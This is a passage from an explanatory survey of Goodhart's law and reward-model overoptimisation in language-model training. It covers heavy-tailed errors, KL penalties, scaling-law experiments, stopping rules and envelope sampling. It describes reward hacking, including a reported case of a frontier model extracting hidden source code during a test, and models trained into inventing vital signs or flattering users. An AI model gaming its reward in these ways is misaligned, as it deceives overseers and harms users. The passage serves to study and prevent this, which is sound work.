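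The correlation between proxy and goal nevertheless falls from 0.71 among all answers to 0.30 among the top 1%, because selection leaves little variation in the proxy but most of the variation in the error. A low correlation among the selected answers is therefore weak evidence that selecting them was a mistake. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that with normal errors the correlation goes to zero extremely slowly as selection becomes stricter.

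### Rare but large errors

Now suppose the reward model scores 999 of every 1,000 answers perfectly, but a fault adds 10 points to the remaining one, whatever its quality. The correlation between proxy and goal is then 0.95, much higher than before. The table shows the average goal value of the selected answers.

| Answers kept | Normal error (correlation 0.71) | Rare fault (correlation 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
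| Top 10% | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Top 1% | 1.88 | 2.43 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.38 | 0.00 |

Mild selection works better with the second proxy because most of its scores are exact. But the answers it ranks in the top 0.1% all have faulty scores, and on average they are no better than answers chosen at random. A developer who compared the two proxies by their correlation with the goal would choose the wrong one for strict selection.

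If every fault adds exactly 10 points, making selection stricter still will start to find the better answers among the faulty ones. This doesn't happen when errors have a sufficiently heavy tail. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, so there are always larger errors to find.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 with an error that follows a heavy-tailed power law. As selection becomes stricter, the average goal value first rises and then falls back to what random choice would give. During this process, the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected answers becomes negative. A poor answer needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and larger power-law errors tend to overshoot it by more, so the poor answers that pass tend to have higher scores than the good ones.

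A rough rule for errors of this kind is that selecting a share of answers smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation before selection, can be counterproductive. With ρ = 0.9, this threshold is about half of the answers. To keep only the top 1% safely, ρ would have to be about 0.99995. The rule does not apply if the goal has a heavier tail than the error, because a few answers are then so good that their quality outweighs any error, and the proxy remains an excellent guide.

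### Limiting departure from the starting model

Training usually penalises the new model for departing from the starting model, in the hope that the reward model will be accurate for answers like those it was trained on. The departure is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers. The divergence is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and at most about 3.6 for best-of-100 sampling.

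Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. A model could add at least 10 points to its average reward by producing errors above 1,000 in 1% of its answers, at a divergence of about 0.15. It could also add at least 10 points by producing errors above a million in one answer in 100,000, at a divergence of only about 0.0003. The developer would then see a large gain in reward from a model that hardly differs from the original, but the average quality of its answers would not have improved.

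If errors are normally distributed, producing errors above 1,000 in 1% of answers would require a divergence of about 5,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that gradually relaxing the penalty raises the goal without limit if the error and the goal are independent, both are light-tailed, and the goal has no upper bound.

The theorem for heavy tails shows that bad models exist within the limit, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. Scores for 16,000 answers written by a language model were roughly normal. They then searched for text that would get extreme scores. Putting the highest-scoring text into 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of 13. But both reward models were small, and a more powerful search might find larger errors.

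Capping the reward would prevent this failure, but it causes another problem when the goal itself has extreme values. For instance, a trading program with capped rewards may be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a bad one.

### Errors that depend on the goal

So far the error has not depended on how good the answer is. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which its spread does, although the error still averages zero at every level of quality. The goal is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the goal value is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. About 97% of the answers that score above 3 are then middling ones with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say the average goal value approaches 0 as selection gets stricter. It actually approaches 1, because the better middling answers need less error to reach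 a high score. Their conclusion still holds, since the average would keep rising if the error did not depend on quality.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that some kinds of dependence do no such harm. Suppose that the goal and the error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. Among answers with a proxy value above a high threshold m, the average goal value is approximately

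m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

The fraction is positive whenever the proxy and the goal are positively correlated before selection. In this case, a positive correlation measured beforehand shows that selection will help, because the relation is the same straight line at every value of the proxy.

That reassurance does not hold with heavy tails. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second example, the goal is never negative and averages 1, and low goal values tend to come with large errors. In one version, only about one answer in 400 has a proxy value above 20, and those answers have an average goal value of about 0.0025. Selection therefore finds almost the worst answers available, whereas with an independent error it could at worst bring no gain. In an earlier example by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the goal has no lower limit, and its average value falls towards minus infinity even though the error has the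 same mean and variance at every goal value.

### An experiment with a known goal

These results describe what could happen. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimising a proxy in the language models of the time. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for the true goal. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and recorded the scores from both the proxy and gold models.

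The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β · log d).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method (this β is not the strength of training). For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the score returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

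Independent normal noise can't explain these curves, because the gold score would then always rise with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues think the fall in the gold score is mainly extremal, meaning that optimisation moved the answers away from those the reward model was trained on. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the gold score falls because the error and the goal are dependent. Both explanations could be true, since a reward model could make its largest errors on strange answers that are also bad.

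Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results and less decline. A larger language model started out better and gained less than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

Human raters' choices are an imperfect proxy for what developers want, but the experiment leaves out this source of error because its gold model stands in for the raters. The gold and proxy models also had the same architecture and may have shared weaknesses that neither score would reveal.

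### Later reward signals

Some newer methods train the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse. The problem therefore persists without a reward model, because the recorded choices are still a proxy.

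A more accurate reward model does not always produce a better language model. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the goal. They compared each reward model's ranking accuracy (the share of cases in which it gives the preferred answer the highest score) with how much training on it improved the goal score. The correlation was below 0.4 for every language model and sometimes negative.

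For maths and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is right or the code passes its tests. This removes errors in predicting taste but leaves others. Shang and colleagues point out that maths checks usually ignore the steps before the answer, and that no set of tests covers everything a program should do. If developers used the lax coding tests that OpenAI found as rewards, training would favour incomplete fixes as much as complete ones.

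Reward hacking means raising a proxy reward in ways that don't serve the goal. For example, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, extracted hidden source code during a test. A checker that looked only at the answer would have given full credit. Because this happened in a test, it doesn't show that training rewarded similar tricks, but it shows that a model of this strength can find them.

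### When nobody can exploit a proxy

Skalse et al. (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the goal. Meeting this condition is much harder than ranking every answer correctly.

| Answer | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1.9 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The proxy ranks the answers in the same order as the goal. But a model that always gives B averages 1 on the proxy and 1.9 on the goal, while one that gives A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time averages 1.2 on both. Switching from the first model to the second raises the proxy and lowers the goal.

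Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a model may choose its actions with any probabilities, every proxy is hackable unless the proxy or the goal is constant, or the proxy merely rescales the goal. The proof relies on average reward being a linear function of how often the model takes each action. If the model must always give the same answer, the proxy in the table is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues also prove that useful unhackable proxies always exist when there are only finitely many possible models.

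The definition is very strict, since a proxy fails it if even one change that raises the proxy slightly lowers the goal, and training might never make that change. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a more practical definition. They require the proxy to correlate with the goal under a starting model, and they define reward hacking as occurring when optimising the proxy gives a worse result on the goal than the starting model did. By this standard, a model whose gold score has passed its peak is not yet hacking the reward if it still scores higher than it did before training. A developer may reasonably care about both standards, because training past the peak is wasted even if the final model is an improvement.

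### Stopping early

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the rise and fall geometrically. Suppose that a model divides a limited amount of effort between checking facts (x) and polishing its prose (y), with x + y no greater than 1:

goal = 2x + y

proxy = x + 2y.

The model starts with 0.2 units each of checking and polish. Training moves it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which adds two units of polish for each unit of checking. The proxy and goal scores both rise until all the available effort is used. After that, the model can raise the proxy only by replacing checking with polish.

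| Stage | Checking | Polish | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Effort runs out | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| End of training | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy's formula stays equally accurate throughout optimisation, but the improvements still available change. The goal's value can therefore peak even without noise or a faulty reward model.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. The developer sets an upper limit on the angle between the directions in which the proxy and the goal increase fastest. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of change falls below its greatest possible rate times the sine of this maximum angle. In the example, the angle is 37°, with a sine of 0.6. The proxy rises at its full rate until effort runs out, then at about a third of that rate. Since a third is less than 0.6, the rule stops training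 at the goal's peak.

In the simulations, the goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The goals and proxies were randomly generated in small artificial environments, so this figure does not estimate how often real developers meet the problem. The stopping rule prevented every decline, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It has to stop optimisation as soon as continuing might reduce any goal within the angle, even if the true goal would have kept improving.

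They also describe a way to train against a whole set of plausible rewards. The developer looks for the model with the best worst-case result across all goals within the assumed angle of the proxy, instead of stopping on the way to the proxy's maximum. In the example, that model spends a third of its effort on checking, and its worst result is 1.33, compared with 1.16 for the model that stopped early. Both guarantees depend on a correct limit for the angle. A developer can estimate this limit by measuring the goal directly for some models, but if the true angle is larger, the protection may fail completely.

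### Choosing which answers to label

The usual remedy is to collect new ratings of the current model's answers, retrain the reward model on them and continue optimising. If α and β stay the same in each round, the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning implies that dividing training into k rounds adds β · d · log k to the final score. Repeated retraining doesn't reduce the loss from ordinary noise, and every round needs new ratings and another training run.

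Dandapanthula and colleagues try instead to find the important errors before the main training begins. Ratings of the starting model's answers will mostly miss an error that affects one answer in a hundred. Their method, envelope sampling, uses all the rewards within a certain distance of the current one. For each possible answer, it finds the highest probability the answer could have after training on any of those rewards, then samples answers in proportion to these probabilities. An answer that is rare now but could become common after training therefore has a good chance of being rated.

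They tested this on a model that writes notes from doctor-patient conversations. An LLM judge scored the notes for completeness and overvalued those with invented vital signs, such as blood pressure readings. The researchers labelled eight notes, had another model revise the judge's instructions using the labels, and trained the note writer against the revised judge.

| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality of notes (0 to 1) |
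|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the harm, but training then improved quality by only 0.007. The quality scores came from GPT-5.6 Terra rather than doctors, and a related model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had revised the judge's instructions. Some of the advantage over ordinary labelling could come from similarities between the two models, though the difference in invented vital signs is too large to dismiss easily.

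In a second test, a model answered trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Optimising against the judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels of ordinary answers left the error rate above 33%, while 256 labels of envelope samples reduced it to 2.1%. The test allowed only two answers to each question, and the researchers calculated the effect of training with the exponential formula instead of training the model. The theory behind the method assumes that the true goal is close to the judge's scores, which developers usually can't verify.

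### Errors that do no harm

A proxy can also be wrong without making the trained model worse. Shang and colleagues show that scoring an answer wrongly usually does no harm if the score is still below the model's current average, because training won't make that answer more common. An exception is the best answer, which the model would then fail to learn.

Some errors in a proxy reward even help training reach the goal. Suppose the best answer deserves a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the model gives the mediocre answer much more often than the best one. Training on these correct rewards first makes the mediocre answer more common, partly by making the best one less common, and then progress almost stops. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, training moves straight towards the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of training,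 such an error can save an arbitrarily long time.

This matters when developers decide whether to give partial credit. The researchers trained a language model to meet two requirements at once, such as starting with a verb. When one requirement was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only complete success taught it both. But in some other cases partial credit worked and rewarding only complete success failed, so neither approach is always better.

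They also find that errors on very rare answers have little effect. This is compatible with the case for envelope sampling because the two results concern different amounts of training. For a fixed amount, an answer can be so rare that training barely affects it, but the longer training continues, the rarer an answer must be for this to hold. The trivia test had a starting error rate of 3.1%, and its training was strong enough to multiply some odds many times over.

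### Whether improvements match

*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that developers should ask whether improvements in the proxy still match improvements in the goal, rather than whether the two are correlated. It compares optimisation to the Watt governor, which adjusts a steam engine's supply of steam to match demand. Optimisation similarly uses feedback to keep the two kinds of improvement matched, and it stops being useful when they diverge.

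The argument fits the effort example, where the proxy rises from 1.6 to 2.0 on the last stretch while the goal falls from 1.4 to 1.0, although the formulas that connect them to checking and polish do not change. It also matches the reason for preferring trial-level surrogacy to a correlation among patients.

A developer can test for matching by saving copies of the model during training, having people rate a sample of answers from each copy, and comparing the change in ratings with the change in reward. Gao and colleagues ran a test of this kind with a gold model in place of people. Small declines are hard to detect. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and people rate 500 answers from each copy, the difference between two copies has a standard error of about 0.06. If the goal fell by 0.02 from each copy to the next, it could therefore decline over several copies before anyone noticed,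 while the reward rose every time.
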